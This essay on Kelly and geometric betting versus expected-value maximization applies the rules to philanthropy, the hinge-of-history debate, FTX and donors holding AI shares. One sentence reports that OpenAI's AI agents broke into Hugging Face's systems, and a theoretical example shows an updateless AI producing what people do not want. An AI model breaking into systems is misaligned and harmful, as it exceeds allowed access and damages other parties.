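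Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) keeps the idea of bargaining but also satisfies the axioms. UDT is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed. Demski considers a superintelligent AI whose designers think human values are equally likely to be about puppies or rainbows. The AI could find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling a world with what its people value is worth 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies, since puppies are harder to make.

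If only the actual world matters, an updateless AI finds out which hypothesis is true and acts on it, as one would hope. But suppose that people who value puppies also value, just as much, the puppies that the AI would have made if people had valued rainbows, and that people who value rainbows likewise value the rainbows it would have made if people had valued puppies. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". The expected value is now 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 for always making rainbows, 90 for always making puppies, and 95 for making whichever people value. The AI will therefore make rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

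Demski proposes that the AI choose its policy by Nash bargaining between the hypotheses. Each hypothesis's fallback is what it would get from an AI that learned human values and acted on them, so neither can end up with less. In this example, neither can gain without the other losing, so the AI sticks to the fallback. In general, an expected-value maximizer would choose the same policy if it started from a particular set of different probabilities, which Demski calls a fair prior as opposed to an honest one. Alice and Bob could likewise fix their weights when they choose the policy, and they would then obey independence. With the numbers above, Alice's weight would be about 3.7 times Bob's.

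One commenter objected that if the values are nosy, the AI should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski agrees, provided that people want an even mixture. But if the 50% expresses uncertainty about their true values, he wants a policy that does well by those values whichever they turn out to be. Both positions are consistent, and choosing between them is much like choosing between the arithmetic and geometric averages. Demski also concedes that his method fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites. No deal can then benefit both, so the product of the gains is never above zero, however much the deal would benefit the other hypotheses.

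### Where the zero points come from

Every version of this argument needs a zero point for each party, and nobody has a general method for finding one. Before maximizing the product, the parties must also rule out any option that leaves someone below their zero point, because two losses multiply to a positive number. Garrabrant mostly applies his methods to what he calls "natural features", such as dollars, which can't fall below zero. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* finds this unsatisfying, since a bargainer's stock of dollars can still go down.

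The same essay points out that the way people are grouped can change the outcome of bargaining. In the three-bettor example, it made no difference whether two people bet separately or as one. But when two groups bargain, each has a fallback as a group, and in general they reach a different deal from the one that all their members would reach by bargaining individually. Garrabrant admits that he has no unified theory, only a reaction to a flawed one, and that many of his essays argued for the approach without drawing attention to gaps like the zero points.

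### Do possible selves have claims?

Alice and Bob both exist, so if the couple ignores Alice, an actual person is worse off, whereas only one of the bettor's two selves will ever exist. Garrabrant correctly points out that the tails-self, if he turns up, will be broke and the heads-self will have no way to send him money. But this only describes the risk and doesn't show that taking it wronged anyone.

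The tails-self has a complaint if he cares only about the money in his own world. But suppose the bettor is a donor who wants to maximize the expected number of lives she saves. Her tails-self shares that aim and would have told her to bet everything on heads. In Demski's terms, her possible selves are nosy neighbors, who care about what happens in each other's worlds. The argument from fairness therefore can't persuade someone who already wants to maximize expected value, because it assumes that her possible selves want something else.

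Giving every possible world a share can also be unfair to people. In Carlsmith's example of the thousand drowning people, rescuing one person for certain leaves a survivor in every possible world, but everyone in the water would vote against it.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of updateless choices as cooperating with one's past self, who at least did exist. That may be a better reason to stick to a policy, but it gives no reason to choose a fair one, since the past self might have wanted to maximize expected value.

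A bettor who accepts the claims of her possible selves may still not choose the Kelly stake. If each self already values money as the logarithm of one dollar plus her wealth, bargaining maximizes the expected logarithm of that logarithm. With a $100 bankroll and the 60% coin at even money, the stake falls from Kelly's $20 to just under $17. Garrabrant isn't sure he would go that far.

The argument is much stronger when the stakeholders are real. If several donors with different beliefs pool their money and each controls a share proportional to her contribution, they make the same total bet as they would have made separately, as long as the odds are fair. No donor can complain that the others took over her share.

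Bargaining among possible selves also makes little difference when gains add up over many bets. *Geometric rationality acts linearly in additive scenarios* describes repeated tosses of a fair coin. Before each toss, the bettor chooses between a bet that pays $2 on heads and one that pays $1 on tails. Two tosses have four equally likely sequences, each with its own possible self. If each self had an equal chance of being put in charge and bet on its own sequence, half the bets would be on heads.

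But the two selves who expect one head and one tail, in opposite orders, do better if they agree to always bet on heads. If each bets on its own sequence, it gets $3 when it is in charge and nothing when the other is, an average of $1.50. If both always bet on heads, each gets $2. Heads then gets 75% of the bets. In longer games, every self who expects more than a third of the tosses to land heads joins the same agreement. That is 83% of them with ten tosses and more than 99.9% with 100, so the bettor ends up choosing heads almost every time, which is also the choice that maximizes expected value. The essay concludes that people should choose between the two rules by considering cases with only one bet left.

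## Betting that one is unusually influential

A donor who thinks the next few years will settle the whole future seems to have a strong reason to spend now, because if she is right, money she saves will do little good later. But if she is wrong, she will have spent money on a false alarm that someone could have used at the real turning point. Her decision depends on how likely it is that her own time is unusually influential, and on how she averages over the possibilities.

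Parfit thought that people now "live during the hinge of history", but he hardly argued for it. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, makes the claim precise enough to assess. He defines the influence of a time as the expected good that one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. Influence in this sense depends on knowledge as well as opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the entire future but had no way of knowing it was not influential.

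The definition matters when deciding whether to give now or later. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return is one percentage point above economic growth, the fund's share of the world economy also grows sevenfold. Someone who cares about the long-run future therefore has a strong reason to wait, unless the present is unusually influential.

Some people believe the present is an unusually influential time because new technologies make extinction unusually likely until humanity grows wiser or spreads to other planets. Others, notably Bostrom and Yudkowsky, believe it because they expect an AI more capable than humans to permanently determine which values control the future.

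### The case against a special present

In his base-rate argument, MacAskill assumes that people should start by treating themselves as random picks from everyone who will ever live. If there will be a trillion trillion people, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people, it is one in 100 million.

Raising the claim's probability from one in 100 million to one in ten would take evidence about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill estimates that this ratio is about 3 for a randomized trial with a p-value of 0.05. When he wrote, the case for a special century consisted of informal arguments rather than data or extrapolated trends.

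MacAskill also finds the claim fishy. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, if someone's reasoning implies that she lives at the most important moment ever, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the reasoning. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si was already telling his ruler that theirs was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". In an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill put the chance that this is the most influential century between 0.1% and 1%, though he called those figures very unstable.

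MacAskill's other argument is inductive. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, knew nothing about most threats to humanity's survival and thought slavery was natural. That person would have done better to pass money on to people today than to try to improve the distant future directly. He thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1920 or 1970. Since knowledge will probably keep growing, people today should expect their successors to spend money better than they can.

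MacAskill grants that the present is unusual. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10^19 times today's economic output, so growth can't stay this fast. Humanity is also most likely to discover a decisive technology when growth is fast. He concludes that influence could easily peak in the next few millennia, but that this gives little reason to think the peak is now rather than in a later century.

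### Disputes over the prior

The philosopher Toby Ord replied, in a comment on MacAskill's 2019 post, that the conclusion depends mostly on the starting probability, or prior, and that MacAskill chose the wrong one. An early extinction or permanent lock-in of values rules out a later one, so the prior should fall over time instead of being spread evenly.

Ord illustrates this with Laplace's law of succession. Suppose the event has the same unknown chance h in every period, and that all values of h from 0 to 1 are initially equally likely. The probability of n quiet periods, in which the event doesn't occur, is the average of (1 − h)^n over those values, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + 1 quiet periods is 1/(n + 2). After n quiet periods, the chance of another is the ratio of the second probability to the first, (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance that the event occurs in the next period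 is 1/(n + 2).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which would put the chance for this century at about 1 in 2,000. But Ord prefers to measure time in lives. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by this measure the coming century is about a twentieth as long as history so far, and the chance is about 5%. A variant he prefers, which gives more weight to values of h near 0 and 1, gives 2.5%. He thinks the available evidence can easily raise either figure above 10%.

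MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives silly results for other superlatives. The first person would have to be 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if she expected billions to follow. The result also depends on whether one starts counting at the beginning of civilization or the origin of mammals. Ord replied that he would use the rule mainly for events that rule out later ones. He also objected that MacAskill's prior implies almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century, whatever the evidence.

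Ord and MacAskill are partly addressing different questions. Ord estimates the chance that a pivotal event happens soon, while MacAskill estimates the chance that people today can do more good per dollar than anyone else. Someone could expect a lock-in within decades and still doubt that money can affect it. But Ord is right that a high chance of such an event makes it much less surprising if this century is the most influential.

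Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill makes a vast future population part of the hypothesis. Anyone who knew that version to be true would have no reason to reduce the risk of extinction, because humanity would be certain to survive. Parfit, by contrast, meant that survival is in doubt.

Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected population be vast. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions. The prior for being among the million most influential is then the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. A 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last adds 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to this average. That alone is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

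MacAskill added a note to his 2019 post saying that the claim worth discussing is that this century is the most influential and that an enormous future follows. But this claim leaves out worlds in which people failed to prevent a disaster they could have prevented. Those people were influential by his own definition, since influence depends on the good they could expect to do, whether or not they did it.

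As for the inductive argument, Mogensen points out that a donor has to compare spending with investing. If the good one can do by investing has risen as much since 1600 as the good one can do by spending, the trend gives no reason to wait. It is also unclear what counts as investing. MacAskill includes time spent recruiting altruists but seems to treat other lasting changes in people's values as direct spending.

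### The leverage penalty

In an earlier answer to Pascal's mugging, the economist Robin Hanson similarly proposed that the prior probability of being able to decide the fate of N people should be inversely proportional to N. Only a few people can be solely responsible for what happens to N others, so a person picked at random has at most a few chances in N of being one of them. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, calls this a leverage penalty. A mugger then gains nothing by naming a bigger number, because the probability shrinks as fast as the number grows.

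Yudkowsky worries that someone with this prior could never notice that she really had such power. In his story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex (10^(10^100)) of lives for $5. When his victim refuses, he tears open the sky to show her that he runs the universe as a computer simulation. She still refuses, because she would need about 10^100 bits of evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one, more than any brain could absorb. Days later, she rejects a colleague's simple equations for dark energy, although they fit every observation, because they would allow humanity's descendants to create a googolplex of people.

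The objection is weaker for stakes that fit inside the known universe. Suppose the 100 billion humans who have lived so far determine whether 10^80 future lives, each a century long, will exist. Yudkowsky puts the prior probability of being one of these early humans at about 10^−68, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Someone looking around a room on Earth gets far more evidence than that, provided few of the future lives are simulations of the past. Being one of 10,000 people whose work saves that future is only ten million times less likely than being an early human.

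This also answers part of MacAskill's argument, because if the future is vast, people today have overwhelming evidence that they live early in history. But everyday observation doesn't show whether the decisive decade is this one or one around 2500.

The penalty also allows the mugger's victim to act on strong evidence. If the torn sky is a billion times likelier when the mugger is honest than when he is lying, her probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to about a billion over N. Multiplying by N lives gives an expected billion lives saved for $5, so she pays. Yudkowsky finds it odd to hand over money while almost certain that it does nothing. If the sky really opened, he would rather conclude that his prior had been wrong. He tentatively accepts the penalty, along with a further penalty for complicated hypotheses, because he knows of nothing better.

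Suppose the world has eight billion people and the evidence raises an agent's probability to 1,000/N. An expected-value maximizer would sacrifice up to about 1,000 lives for the mugger's offer, however large N is. A geometric averager with the same beliefs would sacrifice at most 693 if N is eight billion, and less than a billionth of a life if N is a trillion trillion. Her limit shrinks because the probability is inversely proportional to N, while the logarithm of the prize grows much more slowly than N.

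### One decisive decade in ten

Suppose exactly one of the next ten decades will be decisive, and all ten are equally likely. The good a fund does is proportional to what it spends in that decade. Its managers learn only at the end of each decade whether it was decisive. For now, suppose the fund earns no interest.

If the managers spend everything in the first decade, they have a 10% chance of spending the whole fund in the influential decade. If they spend a tenth in each decade, they are certain to spend a tenth in the influential one. The expected amount is 10% of the fund however they divide it, so expected value doesn't favor any plan. The geometric expectation is zero for any plan that spends nothing in some decade, and it is highest for the even split. The even split is proportional betting, since each decade's share of the fund equals its probability of being the influential one.

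Now raise the first decade's chance to 20%, so that each of the others has about 8.9%.

| Plan when the first decade has a 20% chance | Expected share of the fund used in the decisive decade | Geometric expectation of that share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the first decade | 20% | 0 |
| A tenth in each decade | 10% | 10% |
| 20% in the first decade, 8.9% in each of the others | 11.1% | 10.5% |

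Maximising expected value now means spending everything at once, while following the geometric rule means spending 20%. If the managers follow the geometric rule and the alarm is true, they will have used only a fifth of the fund, and the other 80% will be worth nothing. Averaged over all ten decades, they give up 44% of the expected good, but they never run out of money.

Following the geometric rule takes some courage after a series of false alarms, because the managers must spend a growing share of a shrinking fund. With ten equally likely decades, they spend a tenth of the fund in the first. If that decade turns out not to be decisive, each remaining decade has a one-in-nine chance, so they spend a ninth of what is left, then an eighth, and so on until they spend everything left in the tenth decade. The sum is the same each time. If they instead spent only a tenth of the remainder each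 time, they would have under 4% of the original fund to spend in the last decade, and about 35% would go unused. If the first decade has a 20% chance, the share drops to a ninth after the first false alarm and then rises in the same way.

If leftover money is useless, managers should keep to the same schedule even if they aren't sure that any decade will be decisive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of the ten decades is decisive. After nine decades that weren't, the chance that the tenth will be is only 9%, but the managers should still spend all their remaining money on it.

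MacAskill's case for waiting applies again if savings earn interest. With the first decade's probability at 20%, a real return of just 1% a year makes a dollar saved for 90 years more valuable in expectation than a dollar spent now. A fund that maximizes expected value would then switch from spending everything in the first decade to saving everything for the last. A fund that follows the geometric rule would still set aside 20% of its original money for the first decade and 8.9% for each of the others. Growth multiplies the amount set aside for a given decade by a fixed factor, and under the geometric rule that factor doesn't affect the shares, just as a bookmaker's odds don't.

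Diminishing returns also reduce the difference between the two rules. MacAskill borrows a model from the economist Philip Trammell in which the good done at a time depends on the money spent, how quickly its returns diminish and how influential the time is. With no interest and a 20% chance that the first decade is the decisive one, an expected-value maximizer would put 36% of the fund into that decade if the good done in the decisive decade grows with the square root of spending. If it grows with the logarithm, she would put in 20%, the same as under the geometric rule.

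The geometric rule also makes the dispute between Ord and MacAskill less extreme in its consequences for spending. If their figures are treated as the chance that this century is the decisive one, and money can reach every later century, a donor who accepts Ord's view would spend a little over 10% of her fund this century, and one who accepts MacAskill's would spend between 0.1% and 1%. These amounts still differ at least tenfold, but neither donor spends everything. A donor who gives the two views equal weight would spend about halfway between. By contrast, an expected-value maximizer with linear returns can move the whole fund from one century to another after a small change in the prior.

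### A bettor who forgets

The managers can raise their share after each false alarm only if they remember how many there have been. If every generation of managers thinks its own alarm is the first, the fund has to use the same percentage each time. With ten equally likely decades, a fixed percentage of about 18% gives the highest geometric expectation, which is 7.4% of the fund, compared with 10% if the managers remember.

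Philosophers study bets like this through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her only on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. A drug makes her forget the first waking. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one half, and "thirders" say one third.

Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder*, lets her bet any fraction of her money on the coin, at even odds, each time she wakes. She never learns how much she has. If she bets a fraction b on tails every time, heads multiplies her money by 1 − b, and tails, which brings two bets, multiplies it by (1 + b)². Over many repetitions, her growth rate per experiment is

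√((1 − b) × (1 + b)²).

This is highest when 2/(1 + b) = 1/(1 − b), which gives b = 1/3. Her money then grows by about 9% per experiment. The Kelly stake at even odds is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so a stake of one third matches a two-thirds chance of tails, which is the thirder's view. A Beauty who maximizes expected value bets everything at each waking and loses it all if the coin lands heads.

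The stake is less conclusive evidence of what she should believe. If Beauty chose b on Sunday, when everyone agrees that heads has a probability of one half, she would still pick one third, because tails brings two bets instead of one. So a halfer who plans ahead bets the same amount as a thirder.

Abramowitz also uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that someone accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Suppose Beauty may accept or refuse one bet on Sunday and an identical bet at each waking. The Sunday bet multiplies her wealth by h₀ after heads and t₀ after tails, and each waking bet multiplies it by h or t. A thirder who accepts only bets that raise her geometric expectation requires

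h₀ × t₀ > 1 and h × t² > 1.

A sure loss would require h₀ × h < 1 and t₀ × t² < 1, which multiply to give h₀ × t₀ × h × t² < 1. But multiplying the two acceptance conditions gives h₀ × t₀ × h × t² > 1, so no such Dutch book exists.

A halfer requires only h × t > 1 to accept a bet on waking, so an exploiter can guarantee that she loses money. Suppose the Sunday bet doubles her money after tails and cuts it by 34% after heads, while each waking bet raises it by 50% after heads and cuts it by 33% after tails. She accepts every bet and ends up losing 1% if the coin lands heads and 10% if it lands tails.

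Abramowitz concludes that maximizing the expected value of one gamble at a time is also open to Dutch books. This is true in this game, even for a thirder. She would accept a Sunday bet that halves her wealth after heads and raises it by 51% after tails, and waking bets that each raise it by 90% after heads and cut it by 44% after tails. Together, the bets lose her 5% of her wealth after heads and 53% after tails. Her mistake is to judge the bets separately even though they compound. If she considered them as a package, she would refuse it because its expected value is negative. When the bets are for fixed sums of money, Abramowitz's proof works with sums in place of products, so a thirder who maximizes expected value is safe from Dutch books.

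### Trading decision weight

Garrabrant once conjectured that certain cooperative agents would "Kelly bet influence". Demski found an argument for something similar in a theorem by Andrew Critch, though he means something different by influence.

Critch considers a machine that serves several people with different aims and beliefs. He looks for policies that are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy is better for one of them, by that person's own lights, without being worse for another. Any such policy, he proves, is equivalent to the following procedure:

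1. Give each person a starting weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. At each decision, choose the action that does best on the weighted average of their preferences.
3. After each observation, multiply each person's weight by the probability that he or she gave to that observation, and rescale the weights so that they again add up to 1.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and will divide a cake after seeing a light. Alice is 90% sure the light will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it, and half is worth 20. If the light is red, Alice's weight rises to 90%. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for splitting it, so she gets it all. If the light is green, Bob gets it all. Both prefer this policy in advance, since each expects 27 from it and only 20 from always splitting.

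Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that money moves among Kelly bettors according to Bayes' rule, and the weights change in the same way. Demski therefore describes the members of such a coalition as betting their weight by the Kelly criterion, but he doesn't think it follows that altruists should bet money that way.

Weight differs from money because nobody can spend or save it. Demski compares it to an exchange rate between one person's preferences and another's. A change in weight, however large or small, affects a decision only if it crosses a tipping point. If half the cake were worth 28 to each of them, they would split it whatever the light showed, even though one of them would have 90% of the weight. Someone who wanted weight only for what it could get her would therefore care about these tipping points and have no reason to value it logarithmically.

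It also differs from influence in MacAskill's sense. Suppose Ada and Ben share a fund, with equal weights, and agree that either this decade or the next is decisive. Ada gives this decade an 80% chance and Ben gives it 10%. Both want to spend as much as possible in the decisive decade. Spending a dollar now scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 and saving it scores 0.55, so they save the whole fund. If Ada were 95% sure, they would spend it all now. Their weights follow the Kelly pattern, but they don't divide the fund between the decades as Kelly betting would.

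If this decade turns out not to be decisive, Ada's weight falls from 50% to 18%. Each dollar in the fund also becomes more influential, because the next decade is now certain to be decisive. Both want to spend everything in that decade, so Ada's lost weight makes no difference.

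## Small donors, large pools and shared luck

Most donors to a cause keep separate accounts but pay for the same work. A donor who follows the geometric rule therefore has to decide whether her bankroll is her own money or all the money the cause will have.

Suppose a donor has $1 million for AI safety and other donors have $999 million. Someone offers her an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning. The Kelly stake is 2% of her bankroll, which is $20,000 if she counts only her own money and $20 million if she counts the cause's whole $1 billion. In the second case the stake is 20 times what she has, so she should bet everything.

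### Why caution fades for small donors

If a pool of size W changes by a much smaller amount x, its logarithm becomes

ln(W + x) = ln W + x/W − x²/(2W²) + …

The term x/W is linear, so if it were the only term, every dollar won or lost would count the same. Risk aversion comes from the next term, which is x/(2W) times the size of the first. For a donor who supplies 0.1% of the pool and could lose that whole contribution, this ratio is 1/2,000.

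The table gives the lowest chance of winning at which betting all her money at double or nothing maximizes the whole pool's geometric expectation.

| Donor's share of the pool | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.025% |
| 10% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 63.1% |
| 90% | 78.2% |
| 100% | certainty |

Someone who maximizes expected value would take the bet at any chance of winning above 50%, so the smallest donor is almost risk-neutral, even though she wants the cause as a whole to be cautious.

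The relevant pool of funding may be much smaller than the cause's total funding. Brian Tomasik points out that a start-up charity with only a few willing funders needs stable funding, and can't make up for a lean year by growing instantly after a windfall. Its funders have reason to be cautious even if each supplies a tiny part of what the wider cause receives.

### When many small donors reason alike

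Garrabrant applies this argument to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. If the movement will have plenty of money whatever one donor does, her wealth is a tiny share of the total, and she should maximize its expected value.

He objects that this donor cares about all the money but treats everyone else's share as fixed. Other donors have read the same arguments and face similar choices, so when she decides how to reason, she is partly deciding for them too.

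Suppose 1,000 donors with $1 million each all stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling it. If each bets on a separate coin, the pool grows to $1.02 billion on average, and 95% of the time it ends between about $958 million and $1,082 million. If they all bet on the same coin, there is a 49% chance that the cause loses everything. With a shared coin, the Kelly stake for the whole pool is $20 million, or $20,000 per donor, the same as if each donor considered only her own money.

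Garrabrant accepts that his objection fails when the donors' luck is independent. Even if they all decide alike, the law of large numbers brings them back to roughly maximizing expected value. But a moderate amount of shared luck is enough to undo most of this benefit. If n equal donors each face a standard deviation of σ, as a fraction of their money, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the standard deviation for the pool is

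σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With no correlation, 1,000 donors have about a thirtieth of the risk of one donor. With a correlation of 0.3, they have 55% of one donor's risk, about as much as three or four independent donors would.

Shared luck matters even to a donor who thinks her choice doesn't affect anyone else's. Suppose the others have staked half the pool on heads, at even money, with a 60% chance of winning. The pool will end at 1.5 times its current size or at half of it, so if value is logarithmic in the pool's size, an extra dollar is worth three times as much after a loss as after a win. She should bet on tails, although she expects to lose money, because the others have staked far more than the 20% that is best for the pool. A small donor should be nearly risk-neutral only about risks that the rest of the pool doesn't share.

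### Bankman-Fried's case for bigger bets

In a 2020 Twitter thread, Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, argued for betting more than the Kelly stake. Constantin quotes his reasoning at length in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*. Bankman-Fried imagined having $100,000 and one chance at a bet that wins 10% of the time and pays 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake is about $10,000. He said he would bet more like $50,000, because he was going to donate the money, and problems such as malaria and climate change are so large that each extra dollar would do about as much good as the last.

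The larger stake raises his expected wealth from about $10 million to about $50 million. It lowers the geometric expectation from about $181,000 to about $126,000, which is still better than not betting.

If the bankroll is all the money available to the causes he cared about, he should have bet all $100,000, because the Kelly stake exceeds that amount once the pool is larger than about $1 million. He kept half so that he could bet again after a loss, but that makes sense only if his last dollars are worth more to him than the rest.

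He was wrong, though, to appeal to the size of the problems. How much a donor's loss matters depends on how much others will spend on the same problem. If he were the only person funding work on a trillion-dollar problem, losing everything would leave that work unfunded.

In a 2022 interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested to Bankman-Fried that gambling $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for a person's own benefit but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried completely agreed. He thought a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for it.

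Constantin replies that returns at this scale are not linear. A donor with $2,000 can buy twice as many mosquito nets as one with $1,000, but hardly any organization could use a billion dollars by doing more of the same. FTX's own Future Fund supported many small, new organizations, and a sensible funder funds the best ones first. If the second $10 billion does half as much good as the first, a double-or-nothing bet on the first $10 billion is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above two-thirds.

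Constantin also accuses Bankman-Fried of overlooking that Kelly's formula comes from repeated betting. But Bankman-Fried's example was a single bet, and Samuelson's objection to the Kelly rule holds even for repeated bets.

A donor with $10 billion would be large relative to a small field like AI safety. The argument for small donors depends on other donors still having money when one donor's bet fails. A donor can't rely on that if they supply half the money, or if the other donors made their fortunes in the same market.

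The argument also assumes that only the donor bears the loss. An exchange that gambles with its customers' deposits can ruin people who never agreed to the bet, and charities that hire staff because of a pledge may have to lay them off if the donor loses the money. A proper expected-value calculation would include these harms.

### What the collapse of FTX shows

FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to Constantin, it had fraudulently traded with customers' money and borrowed against its own token, an arrangement that could fail if the token's price fell. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

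The borrowing suggests that FTX's leaders took risks as large as the ones they defended in public. But one bettor's ruin doesn't refute the rule of maximizing expected value, since people who follow it expect to be ruined often.

Bankman-Fried's fraud is a separate matter, because both rules apply only to how much of her own bankroll a bettor should stake, and other people's deposits are not part of it. His views on risk may have made him more willing to use those deposits, but that is a question about his motives.

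The collapse is better evidence about the size of the pool. He was one of effective altruism's main backers, so when he lost his money, many organizations lost funding at once. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

### Wanting to make the difference oneself

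Donors who avoid long shots often say they are risk-averse. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, point out that such a donor may fear either that the world will turn out badly or that her own gift will achieve nothing. The second fear, which they call difference-making risk aversion, can lead her to choose something worse for the people she wants to help.

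Suppose other people's efforts will save ten lives if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. A donor can either save ten more whichever way it lands, or save nobody on heads and 21 on tails. The total is equally likely to be 10 or 20 with the first option and 10 or 21 with the second, so the second is plainly better. But the second option also gives her an even chance of saving nobody herself. If she averages her own contribution geometrically, she will refuse it no matter how many lives she could save on tails.

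The same wish to be sure of having helped can lead a group to a worse outcome. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm and a risky one that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If both men act on this wish, they choose the safe projects, which together save four lives and do some harm. If both choose their risky projects instead, they are certain to save four lives and do no harm.

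The loss can be much larger in a movement with many donors. Suppose each of 1,000 donors can either save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000, and their luck is independent. Together they save 1,000 people if they all play safe, and 10,000 on average if they all take the long shot, with about a 99.95% chance of saving more than 1,000. Yet each donor who takes the long shot has a 99% chance of saving nobody, so a movement of people who dislike that prospect will give up about nine tenths of the lives it could expect to save. But if the long shots all depended on one event, the whole movement would have a 99% chance of saving nobody, and a donor who cared only about the total could reasonably object to that.

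Rio and Renzo could avoid their mistake by being cautious about what they achieve as a pair. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only those two, and suspect that widening it leads back to caring about the world as a whole. Being cautious about how the world turns out might even favour work on catastrophic risks, although they say it can go either way.

Donors who all care about the total can still get a bad result if they differ in how cautious they are. In another of their examples, a cautious person and a risk-neutral person both care only about the number of lives saved. Each makes the choice that seems best whatever the other does, but together they save fewer people than they could have, whichever way the coin lands.

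*Better difference-making views* proposes changes that let people care about making a difference without these problems. One is to sort the outcomes before comparing them, so it no longer matters which outcomes occur together. In the coin example, doing nothing gives a total of 0 or 10, the safe gift 10 or 20, and the other gift 10 or 21. If the donor compares the worst case with the worst and the best with the best, the safe gift adds ten lives in both, while the other adds ten or eleven, so she correctly chooses the other gift. Sorting works here because the comparison no longer depends on whether her own gift saved anyone in the world that comes about, which was what had worried her.

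### Donors whose wealth is in AI shares

Much of the money that AI safety groups hope to receive depends on the share prices of a few AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027.

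The largest existing funder of AI safety nonprofits, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. A *New York Times* article, which Matrice Jacobine (2026) excerpts in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reports that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Unless the nonprofit has sold the shares, their charitable value still rises and falls with Anthropic's value.

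Future donations depend on the same companies. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Tuna and Moskovitz founded. He expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public, Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Olson (2026) predicts in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the two IPOs will create the world's largest charitable organizations. These forecasts cover every kind of charity, and nobody yet knows how much will go to AI safety.

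These donors have separate accounts, but many of them depend on Anthropic's share price. If it halved, the founders' pledge alone would lose $56 billion, about seven times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014. Holding shares in a rival AI company would reduce this risk only a little, because high borrowing costs, trouble at chipmakers or new fears about AI could hurt the whole industry.

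Suppose a cause has 80% of its money in shares that are equally likely to double or halve, and the rest in cash. The shares have an expected return of 25%, but the split with the highest geometric expectation is half shares and half cash. At 80%, the pool will end at either 1.8 or 0.6 times its present size. For a small donor who cares about the logarithm of the pool, an extra dollar is therefore worth three times as much if the shares halve as if they double. This makes a dollar in cash worth 14% more to her now than a dollar in the shares. A dollar in an unrelated investment with the same odds is worth 43% more than a dollar in the shares, so she can take risks but should avoid the one the pool is already taking.

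This assumes that a given amount of money is equally useful in a boom and in a crash. But rapid progress in AI might raise both share prices and the need for safety work, and shareholders would then be richest when their money could do the most good. In the example, keeping the shares is better than moving to cash if safety work matters over 1.5 times as much in the boom as in the crash, and better than moving to the unrelated investment if it matters over three times as much.

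A serious AI accident could have the opposite effect, cutting share prices just as the need for outside scrutiny rose. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Stan says independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else.

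## Gambles with survival, and long shots when the odds are poor

In 1983, the philosopher Thomas Hurka discussed a gamble like pressing a button that has a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of ending it. One press raises the world's expected value by 2%, so someone who maximizes expected value would press it, and would have the same reason to press again whenever the world survived. Ten presses would raise the expected value by 22%, and a surviving world would be 1,024 times as good as today's, but the world's chance of surviving would be about 1 in 840.

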